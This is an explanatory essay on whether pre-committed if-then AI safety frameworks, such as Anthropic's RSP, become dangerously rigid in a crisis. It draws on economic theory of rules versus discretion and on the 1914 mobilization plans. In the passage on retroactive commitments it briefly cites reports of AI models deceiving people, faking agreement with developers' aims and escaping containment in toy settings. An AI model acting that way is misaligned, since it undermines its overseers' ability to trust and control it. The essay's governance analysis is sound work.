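# Can if-then AI safety policies committed to in advance create dangerous rigidity in a crisis?

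## What is an if-then AI safety policy, and when would it be too rigid?

An if-then AI safety policy is a plan, published in advance, for what an AI developer or a government will do if an AI system becomes dangerously capable. It consists of if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated action if a stated condition is met. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it to a general audience in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In the basic form, a developer promises that if an AI model has capability X, the developer will hold back the model's release or further development until protections Y are in place.

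Developers usually publish their commitments in a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to required precautions. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires a response. The trigger is the measured condition that sets off that response in practice, such as a test score or an expert panel's verdict. Safeguards are the security, deployment and monitoring measures that the framework requires. A model can cross the threshold without meeting the trigger, or the reverse, and this causes much of the difficulty with these policies.

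### A worked example

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of those people want to. The fear is that a future AI model could replace the expert and coach any novice with access to it through the work, answering questions and diagnosing problems from photographs.

The threshold in Karnofsky's example, which he calls a "tripwire," is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, this person probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep experience in the field. A "substantial" chance might mean more than 10 percent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic.

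Nobody can test for this directly, since that would mean giving novices a model and some equipment and seeing whether they released a weapon, so developers have to use substitutes. They can give volunteers laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but involve a harmless agent. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model in a chat, to find out where advice helps most, and then turn the transcripts into automated questions. The cheapest method, and the most common one when Karnofsky wrote, is to quiz the model on chemistry and biology.

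Answering quiz questions is far easier than coaching someone through a real attack, so a model that does badly on a quiz is unlikely to be much use as an adviser, but a high score doesn't establish that a model would be useful. A commitment can therefore include a buffer, so that the response begins when tests suggest the capability is near, before there is proof that it has arrived. The threshold is then a one-in-ten chance of a successful attack, while the trigger is a quiz score.

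Once the trigger condition is met, the developer must apply two safeguards. First, it may deploy the model only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined person from getting weapons advice. It can monitor requests, train the model to refuse dangerous ones, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge. It can check these protections by "red teaming", in which a dedicated team attacks them and approves them only if the attacks fail. Second, the developer must secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Training the model to refuse doesn't protect against theft, because someone who has the weights can undo that training.

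If the developer cannot manage both, it should not deploy the model or even store it until it can. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing development earlier, at the first signs that the threshold is close.

### Where these policies came from

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* set out the original case for if-then policies in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wanted developers to state which capabilities their current protections could handle and at what point they would stop development. The attraction was partly political, because people who expected catastrophe soon and people who thought the fear premature could support a policy that would halt development only where tests found danger. METR expected voluntary promises to fall short and offered them as a first step ahead of regulation.

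Anthropic adopted the first such policy in the same month. Anthropic (2023) described "AI Safety Levels", modeled loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, with stricter requirements at each higher level. Anthropic placed its models at the time on the second level and left the fourth undefined. The policy implied that the company would temporarily pause training if capabilities outran its safety work. Anthropic called the commitments its "current best guess" and said that it would almost certainly have to revise them.

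In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to write their own frameworks. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), they promised in extreme cases to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The full text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also allows the signatories to change their approach as the science develops, if they publish their reasons.

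The practice is now common among leading developers. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and describe the frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management AI organizations currently use. They are much less sure that the frameworks work, because most are recent, outside checks on compliance have been limited, and no standard audit exists. A few jurisdictions have started to turn parts of the practice into law.

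### The five parts of a plan

Any plan of this kind has five parts, whether or not they are all written down: a trigger, a response, a decider, an exit condition, and a procedure for amendment. The decider is the person or body that rules on whether the trigger has fired and orders the response. The exit condition specifies when the response, such as a pause, ends.

In the weapons example, the trigger is a test result close to the tripwire, and the response is the pair of safeguards, with a halt if they are late. The exit condition is that the safeguards work, at which point the halt ends. The decider is less clear, because Karnofsky mentions company boards, outside auditors and, in time, regulators, but gives none of them the final say. His example has no procedure for amending the policy.

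Company frameworks are uneven in the same places. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve of them and found some form of accountability and some provision for updates in all twelve. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. How a halt ends is not listed separately among the nine common elements compared, and readers generally have to infer that it ends when the safeguards are ready. That is good enough when the safeguards are achievable. But METR acknowledged in 2023 that adequate protection for the most extreme capabilities might depend on major advances in basic science. In that case, the pause would have no foreseeable end.

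A slow procedure for amending a policy makes it harder to drop a promise under pressure, but also harder to correct a mistake in time. METR wanted developers to make sure that policy changes were not rushed or opaque, and Anthropic's original rules required its board to approve any change after consulting a separate body, the Long Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has still amended its policy often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4.

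### How a plan can be too rigid

A flawed plan usually does little harm, because someone notices the flaw and fixes it. A crisis, meaning a situation that combines high stakes, little time and poor information, removes that chance. Suppose that a model in its last week of training unexpectedly begins to pass weapons tests while the company's security staff are investigating a break-in. The executives have a few days to decide whether to stop. They don't know whether the tests are sound or whether the intruder took the weights, and either stopping or carrying on could do serious damage. A plan written in calmer times is most useful at such a moment, because the executives don't have to improvise. But the people who wrote it were guessing at the facts, and nobody now has time to check their guesses.

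A plan is rigid when it cannot adapt its response to facts its writers did not foresee. This rigidity can arise in different parts of the plan.

A misleading test score can trigger the policy. AI models sometimes do well on a test because they have memorized similar problems from their training data. If a set of biology questions leaked onto the web, a new model could absorb the answers and score above the threshold. The framework would then require the developer to withhold the model, even if it lacked the dangerous ability the test was meant to detect. METR worried in 2023 that tests good enough to catch early warning signs might also produce constant false alarms. Testers also sometimes fail to draw out an ability that a model has, and then the plan gives no warning.

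A response can also lack intermediate steps. Read literally, the weapons example forbids a developer without adequate security from even storing the model. A company that discovered the dangerous ability only after training would have to permanently delete its work because of a test that might be wrong. METR's version of the same case is less strict. The developer must secure the weights as well as possible and build no further models with such capabilities until security improves. Bengio and colleagues note that some real frameworks include deleting the weights among their commitments, while others go only as far as pausing development.

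Finally, a plan may be impossible to stop or change once it has begun. For example, a developer might halt all training when a trigger fires, under a policy that lifts the halt only after a three-month outside audit. In the second week, its engineers might find a serious flaw in a model already in public use that they can fix only with more training, which the halt forbids. Even if everyone involved agreed that the rule was now doing harm, none of them would have the authority to suspend it.

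These faults are worse in combination. A false alarm does little harm if the first step is mild and somebody can call it off, but it could cause a crisis if the only response is drastic and irreversible.

This is not an argument against strict rules, since a rule can require a lot and still leave room to adapt. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite a US aviation standard under which the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Few rules are stricter, yet engineers can choose how to meet this one and can switch when a better method comes along. A lenient rule can also be rigid. If developers had to file one standard form for every model above a fixed amount of training computation, complying would take almost no effort, but the rule would keep missing dangerous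 models below that amount, however many appeared.

The aviation standard fixes the acceptable risk and leaves the means open. Limits on AI risk would also leave developers more room to adapt than other kinds of threshold, and Koessler and colleagues see it as one merit of these limits that they help to avoid locking in safety measures too early. But risk limits are for now the hardest thresholds to measure, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, which are easier to test. They advise against making a risk limit the sole basis of a strict decision rule.

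### Two opposite worries

A policy written to prevent a disaster might require the more dangerous action in some crises. Many people have blamed the outbreak of war in 1914 on mobilization plans with this flaw. METR described one way this could happen with AI: cautious developers slow down while incautious ones move ahead as fast as they can. METR proposed letting a developer continue if it believed that its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky later suggested a much shorter escape clause, which would let a company stop complying with its commitments if someone not bound by them was close to building more capable models.

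But a policy loose enough to avoid the first danger may bind nobody. In a close race, some rival will often be near the lead, and the short clause lets the company that wants to carry on judge how near. Vague wording has much the same effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already used would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that newer and fuller frameworks still had "weak teeth", and that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to decide.

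Tighter wording won't necessarily fix the problem, because a company can avoid a burdensome rule by never admitting that its trigger has been met. Anthropic cited that temptation when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Reaching one of the higher thresholds would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached one.

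## Why bind yourself before a crisis instead of deciding when it comes?

The obvious objection to binding yourself is that you will know more later. A company that waits until a dangerous capability appears can look at the facts and pause if a good rule would have called for it. On this view, freedom to choose can never do worse than a rule. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, a review of the dispute over how central banks should act, describes this as the general weakness of the case for rules until 1977. The economist Milton Friedman had argued for rules decades earlier, but his argument depended on policymakers not knowing how strongly or how soon their actions would take effect, so it seemed to give policymakers who did know no reason to adopt a rule.

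### Time inconsistency

The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) then found a case for rules that holds even when policymakers are well informed and well meaning. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, they described a flood plain where it would be best for society if nobody built houses. Once people have built there, the best course is to protect them with expensive dams and levees, so a government that takes each decision on its merits will pay for the dams. People foresee this and build. If everyone knew that the government would never pay for dams, or if a law forbade the houses, the plain would stay empty and taxpayers would avoid the expense.

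Refusing to build dams was the best plan only until the houses were built, even though nobody in this story made a mistake or acted in bad faith. Economists call this time inconsistency. Patents pose the same problem. People have more reason to invent if they expect protection, but once an invention exists, society gains most by letting everyone copy it. A government that decided about protection only after each invention would always decide against it, and inventors would learn that inventing wasn't worth the effort.

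Kydland and Prescott make the argument in general form using two periods. The government chooses a policy in each, π₁ and then π₂, and the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂. Because people look ahead, x₁ depends on π₂ as well as on π₁. By the second period x₁ is already fixed, so a government choosing the best π₂ from that point ignores how the expectation of π₂ affected x₁, even if it weighs every future consequence of its choice. Its choice matches the best overall plan only if that expectation had no effect on x₁, or if a different x₁ would have made no difference to welfare.

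Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, gives two conditions for the problem. People's present choices must depend on what they expect the policymaker to do later, and those choices must also affect others. Both can hold inside an AI company. Suppose the staff expect a new model to be released on schedule whether or not its security is ready. The sales team signs up customers, and the engineers work on features instead of security. If tests then show that the model is dangerous, delaying it means breaking contracts and waiting months for security work that nobody has started. Releasing the model with a few hasty protections may look like the least bad option, although much of the risk falls on people outside the company. If the staff had known that the company would not release an unprotected model, the engineers would have started on security a year earlier, and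 the company might never have faced this choice.

### Gaining strength by giving up options

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict, had reached a related conclusion two decades earlier. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice, provided the other side knows it. He later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school and that he then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

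His example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows its worth to the buyer, so he won't believe the buyer's refusal to go higher. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

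The bet works only if the seller sees it and the buyer cannot get out of it. Otherwise, as Schelling points out, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. The seller might also offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet. Schelling therefore looked for arrangements that are harder to undo. A buyer can act through an agent whose directors have authorized $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. A union can rouse its members until its negotiators would lose their jobs if they accepted less. A party that expects many later negotiations can stake its reputation, because everyone it deals with afterwards will remember if it backed down.

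An AI company faces negotiations of this kind with customers who want early access and investors who want revenue. A manager who refuses a large customer on her own judgment invites the customer to press harder. If only the board can waive the rule, and the customer knows this, the manager is in the position of Schelling's agent and they have much less to argue about.

Schelling's account of threats applies even better to the company's own departments. A threat may be something nobody would want to carry out, such as a ruinous strike over a few cents. The more certain it is that the threatener would carry it out, the less likely they are to have to. A company that will certainly withhold a model until its safeguards are ready gives its staff a strong reason to have them ready, and so may never need to withhold anything. But if no amount of work could produce the safeguards in time, the threat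 changes nobody's behavior and the company has to carry it out.

Rival developers are harder to influence this way. Schelling's tactics leave the other party with the last chance to avoid an outcome that is bad for both, as when one driver speeds up until he can't stop, so the other has to give way. But a developer that pauses alone does its rivals no harm. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a lone pause as an opportunity. By then he was at Anthropic and had led the drafting of its new policy, so he was defending his own decision to drop the implied promise of such a pause. His point still agrees with Schelling's reasoning.

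Commitments can also conflict. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller who bargain by letter, and each letter binds its writer once signed. If the buyer commits to $16,000 while the seller's commitment to $19,000 is in the post, there is no sale, although both would have preferred one and each acted sensibly on what he knew.

### What makes a safety framework credible

Most safety frameworks have nothing like the $5,000 forfeit. The company that wrote the policy can rewrite it, and no outside party collects a penalty. Only the risk to its reputation holds the company to the policy, and that risk depends on how firmly people believe the promise. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees describing the RSP as an explicit commitment, unlike any vaguer promises, and urging him to hold the company to it. Karnofsky responds to this sort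 of complaint in the post, saying that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that he wishes the original had given less of an impression of binding the company. But that impression gave the promise whatever force it had, and a company that benefits from seeming bound can't expect to revise its policy without hurting its reputation.

Stokey explains that reputation can keep a policymaker honest without any legal constraint if the situation recurs, people care enough about the future, and the public can see what the policymaker does. She discusses a central bank that can control inflation either by fixing its exchange rate or by limiting the growth of the money supply. The public can see the exchange rate, but in her model it has to infer money growth from inflation, so a run of bad luck can destroy trust in a bank that has kept its word on money growth. A bank that can bind itself should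 choose whichever method controls inflation more closely, while one that depends on its reputation should prefer to fix the exchange rate, even if that is somewhat less accurate.

The same reasoning applies to triggers. Outsiders can check a published score on a fixed test far more easily than a panel's private verdict that a model would substantially help a terrorist, although the verdict may be a better measure of danger. A company with only its reputation at stake therefore has some reason to accept a cruder trigger that others can verify.

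Schelling also warns that a wage demand of $2.07½ is hard to defend as final, because the other side can always ask why not $2.02¼. Negotiators do better to commit to a principle, such as a cost-of-living increase, that determines the number. A developer that promises to stop at a 10 percent chance of a successful attack will face the same question about 12 percent. A promise never to release a model that could coach a terrorist is easier to defend, but it leaves more room to argue about whether a particular model could do that. Schelling calls this sort of argument "casuistry" and treats it as a standard way out of a commitment. Someone who wants to concede reinterprets the promise so that the concession doesn't break it.

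### What a written line changes for an AI developer

The pressure to set a safety rule aside is likely to be greatest when the rule applies. METR expected the ability to help with biological weapons to arrive together with very beneficial abilities, such as medical research. A model that triggers the rule may therefore be the company's most impressive product yet, with customers waiting for it. The people in charge may also have changed. Stokey considers a government that is randomly farsighted in some periods and myopic in others. A well-designed rule restrains the myopic government a good deal and the farsighted one only slightly, so it is worth having if myopic governments are likely enough. For the same reason, executives who trust their own judgment might still want a rule to restrain their successors.

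Standards can also slip unnoticed if nobody has written them down. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short post from 2025, imagines a policy written in 2020 that calls for a pause if an AI system appears to deceive people or to fake agreement with its developers' aims, breaks out of containment in a toy example, or shows some degree of agency, meaning the ability to pursue a goal through its own actions. By 2025, according to the post, AI models had done or nearly done all of these things, and development had continued. The post proposes that companies act as if they had made these commitments in 2020, and pause until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed and the companies have put them in place.

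This is weak evidence of drift, because nobody made these promises in 2020 and it is easy to choose triggers after seeing what happened. Some of the change also came from learning. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces, whereas they now browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks by themselves (Anthropic, 2026). A promise to stop at "some degree" of agency would have blocked what is now an ordinary product. The trigger about deception is easier to defend today. But without a written standard, it is hard to tell whether people relaxed because they learned that a behavior was harmless or because they got used to it. If a company has written down its standard, somebody has to propose changing it, and outsiders can compare the old version with the new.

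Staff can plan for a threshold they know in advance. METR wanted developers to work out ahead of time which tests mattered most and which protections to improve first. In his Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky describes a company that expects a dangerous capability in a given number of years and works backward to the people and money it must assign now. He quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. Rivals can also respond to a published commitment. Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top," and reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. Publicity helps even without a binding promise. *AI companies' commitments*, a post from the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, advises companies to announce good safety measures as well as take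 them, partly because a company is more likely to do what it has announced.

Karnofsky now argues that most of these benefits never required an unbreakable promise, because a company will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it has publicly linked to safety. Anthropic credits its policy with driving some of its safety work, and the 2026 version relies largely on this kind of pressure. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals." Fear of embarrassment may well be enough to make a company hire a security team two years ahead, but it is a weaker protection when a finished and valuable model is waiting for release.

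### The trade-off in numbers

A small calculation shows when a binding rule is better than deciding during the crisis. Suppose a trigger has fired and the company must pause development. The right pause is either 8 or 16 weeks, with equal odds, depending on what its engineers find. The company will be able to see which is right, but under commercial pressure it will choose a pause 6 weeks too short. The loss from a wrong pause is the square of the error in weeks, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

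Under discretion, the company pauses for 2 weeks when it should pause for 8, and for 10 when it should pause for 16. The error is always 6 weeks and the loss is always 36. If the company instead commits in advance to 12 weeks, regardless of what its engineers find, the pause is either 4 weeks too long or 4 weeks too short. The loss is 16 either way, which is lower than under discretion.

If the right pause could instead be 6 weeks or 26 weeks, the best fixed rule is 16 weeks, which misses by 10 weeks each time, for a loss of 100. Discretion still misses by only 6 weeks, for a loss of 36, so the company should keep its freedom to choose.

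| Right pause (equal odds) | Best fixed rule | Average loss under the rule | Average loss under discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 16 weeks | 12 weeks | 16 | 36 |
| 6 or 26 weeks | 16 weeks | 100 | 36 |

The same arithmetic gives a general result. If the right pause has an average length of μ weeks and a variance of σ² (the average squared distance from μ), the best fixed rule is a pause of μ weeks, and its expected loss is σ². If pressure biases the company's choice by b weeks, discretion has a loss of b². The company should therefore bind itself if σ² is smaller than b². The two losses are equal at a bias of 4 weeks in the first example and 10 weeks in the second.

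The relevant uncertainty is what remains after the trigger fires. A vague trigger, which could indicate anything from a minor flaw to an imminent disaster, leaves a wide range of possible responses and favors discretion. Better tests make the trigger more precise, which narrows that range, makes a fixed response safer, and strengthens the case for committing in advance.

Economists have studied this trade-off in much richer settings. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, consider a person deciding how far to restrict her own future spending. She expects to learn more about her needs later, which is a reason to keep her options open, but she also expects to be tempted to overspend. They find that she should allow herself less flexibility as the temptation grows relative to the spread of her possible needs. This is the comparison between b² and σ² in another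 form. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, similarly finds that in firms, a principal should leave a decision to a better-informed subordinate, rather than ask for advice and decide alone, unless their interests differ too much relative to the principal's uncertainty. Halac and Yared apply the idea to governments inclined to overspend, and observe that a fiscal constitution cannot prescribe a policy for every contingency.

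The best arrangement for Amador and colleagues' saver always includes a minimum level of savings. Beyond a certain point, no genuine need would justify spending more, so the wish to do so can only come from temptation, and the freedom to act on it has no value. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a minimum pause that it may extend but not shorten. *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, by Ambrus and Egorov, later corrected two of Amador and colleagues' results. The best contract can sometimes include "money-burning," a deliberate waste of resources, in cases where the original paper had ruled it out.

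Amador and colleagues also find that the trade-off between commitment and flexibility disappears if an outsider can verify the person's needs, because she can then write them into the contract. In the pause example, the company faces the trade-off only because it knows whether it is in the 8-week or the 16-week case but cannot prove it. If an auditor could tell the two cases apart, the company could promise 8 weeks in one and 16 in the other.

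### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that a company knows the average length of the right pause when it writes the rule. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many of the tests and protections then in use might look ill-conceived after a year or two. Suppose a company commits to 12 weeks because it expects the right pause to be 8 or 16 weeks, but it turns out to be 16 or 24. The rule is 4 or 12 weeks too short, and its average loss rises from 16 to 80, which is far worse than discretion. The new loss is the variance, 16, plus the square of the company's 8-week error in estimating the average, 64.

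It also assumes that the company sees the right answer clearly in a crisis, which may not be true. If haste and poor information add a random error of 5 weeks in either direction to the 6-week bias, the loss under discretion rises from 36 to 61. This strengthens the case for a rule, though not enough to reverse the result in the second example.

Squaring the error gives the same penalty to a pause that is too short as to one that is too long by the same amount, and it ignores what happens during the pause. In the second example, a company under pressure that needed a 6-week pause would take none. The calculation gives this the same penalty as pausing for 20 weeks instead of 26, because both pauses are 6 weeks too short. But skipping the pause could be much worse if even a short one would let engineers find a fatal flaw.

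The calculation also assumes that the company obeys the rule rather than avoiding it by never admitting that the trigger has been met. Karnofsky recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. The calculation also leaves out other actors. It omits engineers who prepare earlier because they know the rule, which makes binding look less useful than it is. It also omits rivals who gain from a pause and other parties whose own commitments might conflict with this one.

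Nobody has measured the bias or the variance for a real AI company, and much of the disagreement about these policies comes from different guesses about their size. People who want the strictest commitments usually expect companies to yield to pressure, so they assume a large b. Karnofsky puts more weight on σ². He calls a rigid commitment a "double-edged sword" because it makes it harder to do the wrong thing if the people who wrote it predicted the future well, and harder to do the right thing if they didn't. His account of the pressure inside Anthropic suggests that b is not small either.

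Whether to commit in advance may also depend on the particular promise, even within one policy. The right length for a pause could vary enormously with the facts, whereas many different dangers call for the same basic protections. In 2024 Karnofsky gave strong security for model weights as an example of a measure likely to be useful even against risks nobody had yet thought of, which would make it a good candidate for a firm commitment. By 2026 he was less sure. He still thought weight security was extremely important, but worried that focusing on it had led Anthropic to neglect more ordinary security work.

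## Did rigid mobilization plans force the war of 1914?

The outbreak of the First World War is the standard example of harm caused by plans fixed in advance, and so an obvious warning for anyone drafting an if-then policy for AI. Historians now accept much less of the familiar account than they once did, though they disagree about what should replace it. In that account, no great power wanted a general war in the summer of 1914, but each had a detailed plan for mobilizing its army by rail and could not risk starting later than its rivals. The account also holds that once the first orders went out, politicians could not turn back because of the timetables.

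The crisis began on 28 June, when Gavrilo Princip, a member of a secret pan-Serb organization, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary won the backing of its ally Germany and sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July. Gavin writes in *Crisis Instability and Preemption* that any sovereign state would have found the terms difficult or impossible to accept. Russia saw itself as Serbia's protector and had an alliance with France. Britain had looser ties to both and stayed undecided until almost the end of the crisis.

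### Why armies ran on timetables

Mobilization turned a peacetime army into a wartime one. A government called up its reservists, armed them and sent them by train to areas near the frontier. Railways made this possible for armies of millions. Prussia used railways so well in its wars between 1864 and 1871 that other countries, especially France and Russia, saw that they had to catch up.

A railway line can carry only so many trains a day, and each train needs an engine, a free track and somewhere to unload. Soldiers and their guns also have to arrive at about the same time. Staff officers therefore planned the movements in advance, and changing one train's route could disrupt all the trains behind it. Chicago Boyz (2018), a blog retelling the popular story, puts the German deployment at 11,000 trains, crossing given stretches of track at ten-minute intervals. Turning such a movement around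 halfway risked separating the men from their ammunition.

Some phases of the plans were stricter than others. In *The Schlieffen Plan* (Université de Liège, 2014), the historian Christophe Bechet divides a German war plan into four phases: mobilization, rail transport, deployment near the front, and opening operations. The first three were fairly strict, but the fourth was much looser, because German officers thought it a fantasy to settle the details beyond the first days' march. Stein, in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021), describes a stricter plan against France, with a destination set for every day. The two accounts disagree about how strictly the marches were planned, but the difficulty in July 1914 was mainly with rail transport.

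Each country's timetable was also a problem for the others, because an army that finished deploying first could attack an opponent that was still assembling. If Russia started to mobilize, Germany lost part of its lead every day, even if Russia meant the mobilization only as a precaution. The plans therefore had interlocking triggers, where one government's response met the condition for another's.

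### What each plan ruled out

Germany expected to fight France in the west and Russia in the east. Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of its General Staff, wrote a memorandum in December 1905 on how to avoid fighting both at full strength. The German army would go around the French fortresses through Belgium and the Netherlands, destroy the French army about forty days after mobilization, and then turn on Russia. According to Stein, the staff never worked out the move against Russia. The plan also assumed that Russia would be as weak as it was in 1905, when it had just gone through a lost war and a revolution.

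For years the German General Staff kept a second deployment plan ready that placed the main force facing Russia. Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, Schlieffen's successor, dropped it in the winter of 1912–13 because he was convinced Germany would have to fight on both fronts regardless. From then on, Germany could not go to war with Russia without attacking France first.

Moltke also took the Netherlands out of the invasion plan, so that Germany could keep trading through a neutral neighbor if Britain blockaded its ports. That left a narrower corridor through Belgium, blocked by the fortress of Liège, which the army now had to seize in the first days of a war. So while other armies could mobilize and then wait, the German army had to invade a neutral country almost at once.

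In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), a written debate by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, the historian Stephen Schuker says that the Russian army could have stood fully mobilized on the frontier for several weeks without acting, whereas German mobilization unavoidably meant war.

Russia's ministers wanted to threaten Austria-Hungary without threatening Germany. On 25 July they approved a partial mobilization of the four military districts facing Austria-Hungary, to be carried out later if necessary. They meant it mainly as a signal. According to Schuker, nobody on the army staff told them that it would obstruct a later full mobilization and throw the Warsaw district into chaos. That district, in Russian Poland, bordered both Germany and Austria-Hungary. If Germany then entered the war, the Russian army would be only partly mobilized, and organized to fight Austria-Hungary. France disliked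 the idea because mobilizing only against Austria-Hungary would leave Germany free to send more troops west.

On paper, Austria-Hungary had the most flexible plan. *The First World War*, Manfried Rauchensteiner's history of the Habsburg monarchy's last years, describes a reserve called the B Echelon, about the size of one army, which could go either to Serbia or to the Russian front. Rauchensteiner shows that the staff had even prepared for the possibility that Russia would join after the war with Serbia had started, outlining the railway procedures and calculating the times. Their chief, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, reported on this to the Emperor in April 1914.

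When the case arose, Colonel Johann Straub, the head of the staff's railway office, said the railways could not cope if the army sent south suddenly changed direction. Germany was pressing Conrad to treat Serbia as a sideshow, but Conrad's supreme commander wanted to defeat Serbia first, and Rauchensteiner observes that the railway problem gave Conrad a plausible argument for doing that. Straub may well have been right, but a technical objection is hard to judge when it supports what the person relying on it already wants to do.

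### From 28 July to 4 August

| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. |
| 29 July | Austria-Hungary shells Belgrade. Russia orders partial mobilization. The Tsar agrees to general mobilization, then withdraws his consent. Britain warns Germany that it would probably join a continental war. |
| 30 July | At 3 a.m. the German chancellor presses Vienna to accept a negotiated settlement. In the afternoon the Tsar agrees to general mobilization again. |
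| 31 July | The news reaches Berlin, which gives Russia twelve hours to back down. |
| 1 August | France and Germany order mobilization. Germany declares war on Russia. |
| 2 August | The first official day of German mobilization. |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France. |
| 4 August | German troops enter Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany. |

Russia had begun its preparations earlier than these dates suggest. On 24 and 25 July its government decided on measures that would let it mobilize faster, and tried to keep them secret. The historian Marc Trachtenberg takes the secrecy as evidence that the Russians knew how risky the measures were. The Germans found out anyway. Moltke argued in a memorandum to the chancellor, published as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (1914), that Germany's military position was getting worse by the day while its neighbors prepared. The published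 text is dated 29 July, although Trachtenberg gives 28 July.

Until then the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had encouraged Austria-Hungary to crush Serbia in a local war, assuming that Russia was bluffing. On 29 July he learned of Russia's partial mobilization. That night he told Vienna that Germany must refuse to let itself be dragged "wantonly and without regard to our advice, into a world conflagration." Trachtenberg attributes this change of mind to the Russian order, but the British warning came the same day, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

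Within hours, the limited mobilization seems to have achieved much of what the Russian ministers hoped for. But the Tsar's generals wanted full mobilization, which the limited one would obstruct, and his foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, persuaded him that Germany had in effect already chosen war. The Tsar ordered general mobilization on the afternoon of 30 July. On the 31st, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, offered to support any reasonable German proposal and said that Britain would stand aside if France and Russia rejected it. The Italian historian Luigi Albertini, whom Trachtenberg quotes, thought that Grey had probably not yet drafted this message when Berlin heard about the Russian order, and that such an intervention could have been decisive six or seven days earlier.

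### Could the German army have turned east?

The best-known episode took place in Berlin on 1 August. Kaiser Wilhelm II had just signed the mobilization order when a report arrived from London that Britain might stay neutral and keep France neutral as well. If France stayed out, Germany could fight only Russia, and the overjoyed Kaiser wanted to send the army east.

In the popular account, Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions, and that the arrangements had taken a year to work out and could not be changed. The Kaiser answered, "Your uncle would have given me a different answer." The uncle was Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, who had won Prussia's wars against Austria and France.

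There is good evidence for the substance of Moltke's refusal. According to the diary of Admiral Georg von Müller, head of the Kaiser's naval cabinet, which the international relations professor Dale Copeland quotes, Moltke said that the whole army would fall into disarray and lose any chance of winning, and that German patrols had already entered Luxembourg. The main movement had not begun, since the mobilization order, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*, makes 2 August the first day of mobilization. Moltke's problem was that he had no current plan for sending the army anywhere else, not that the trains had already left.

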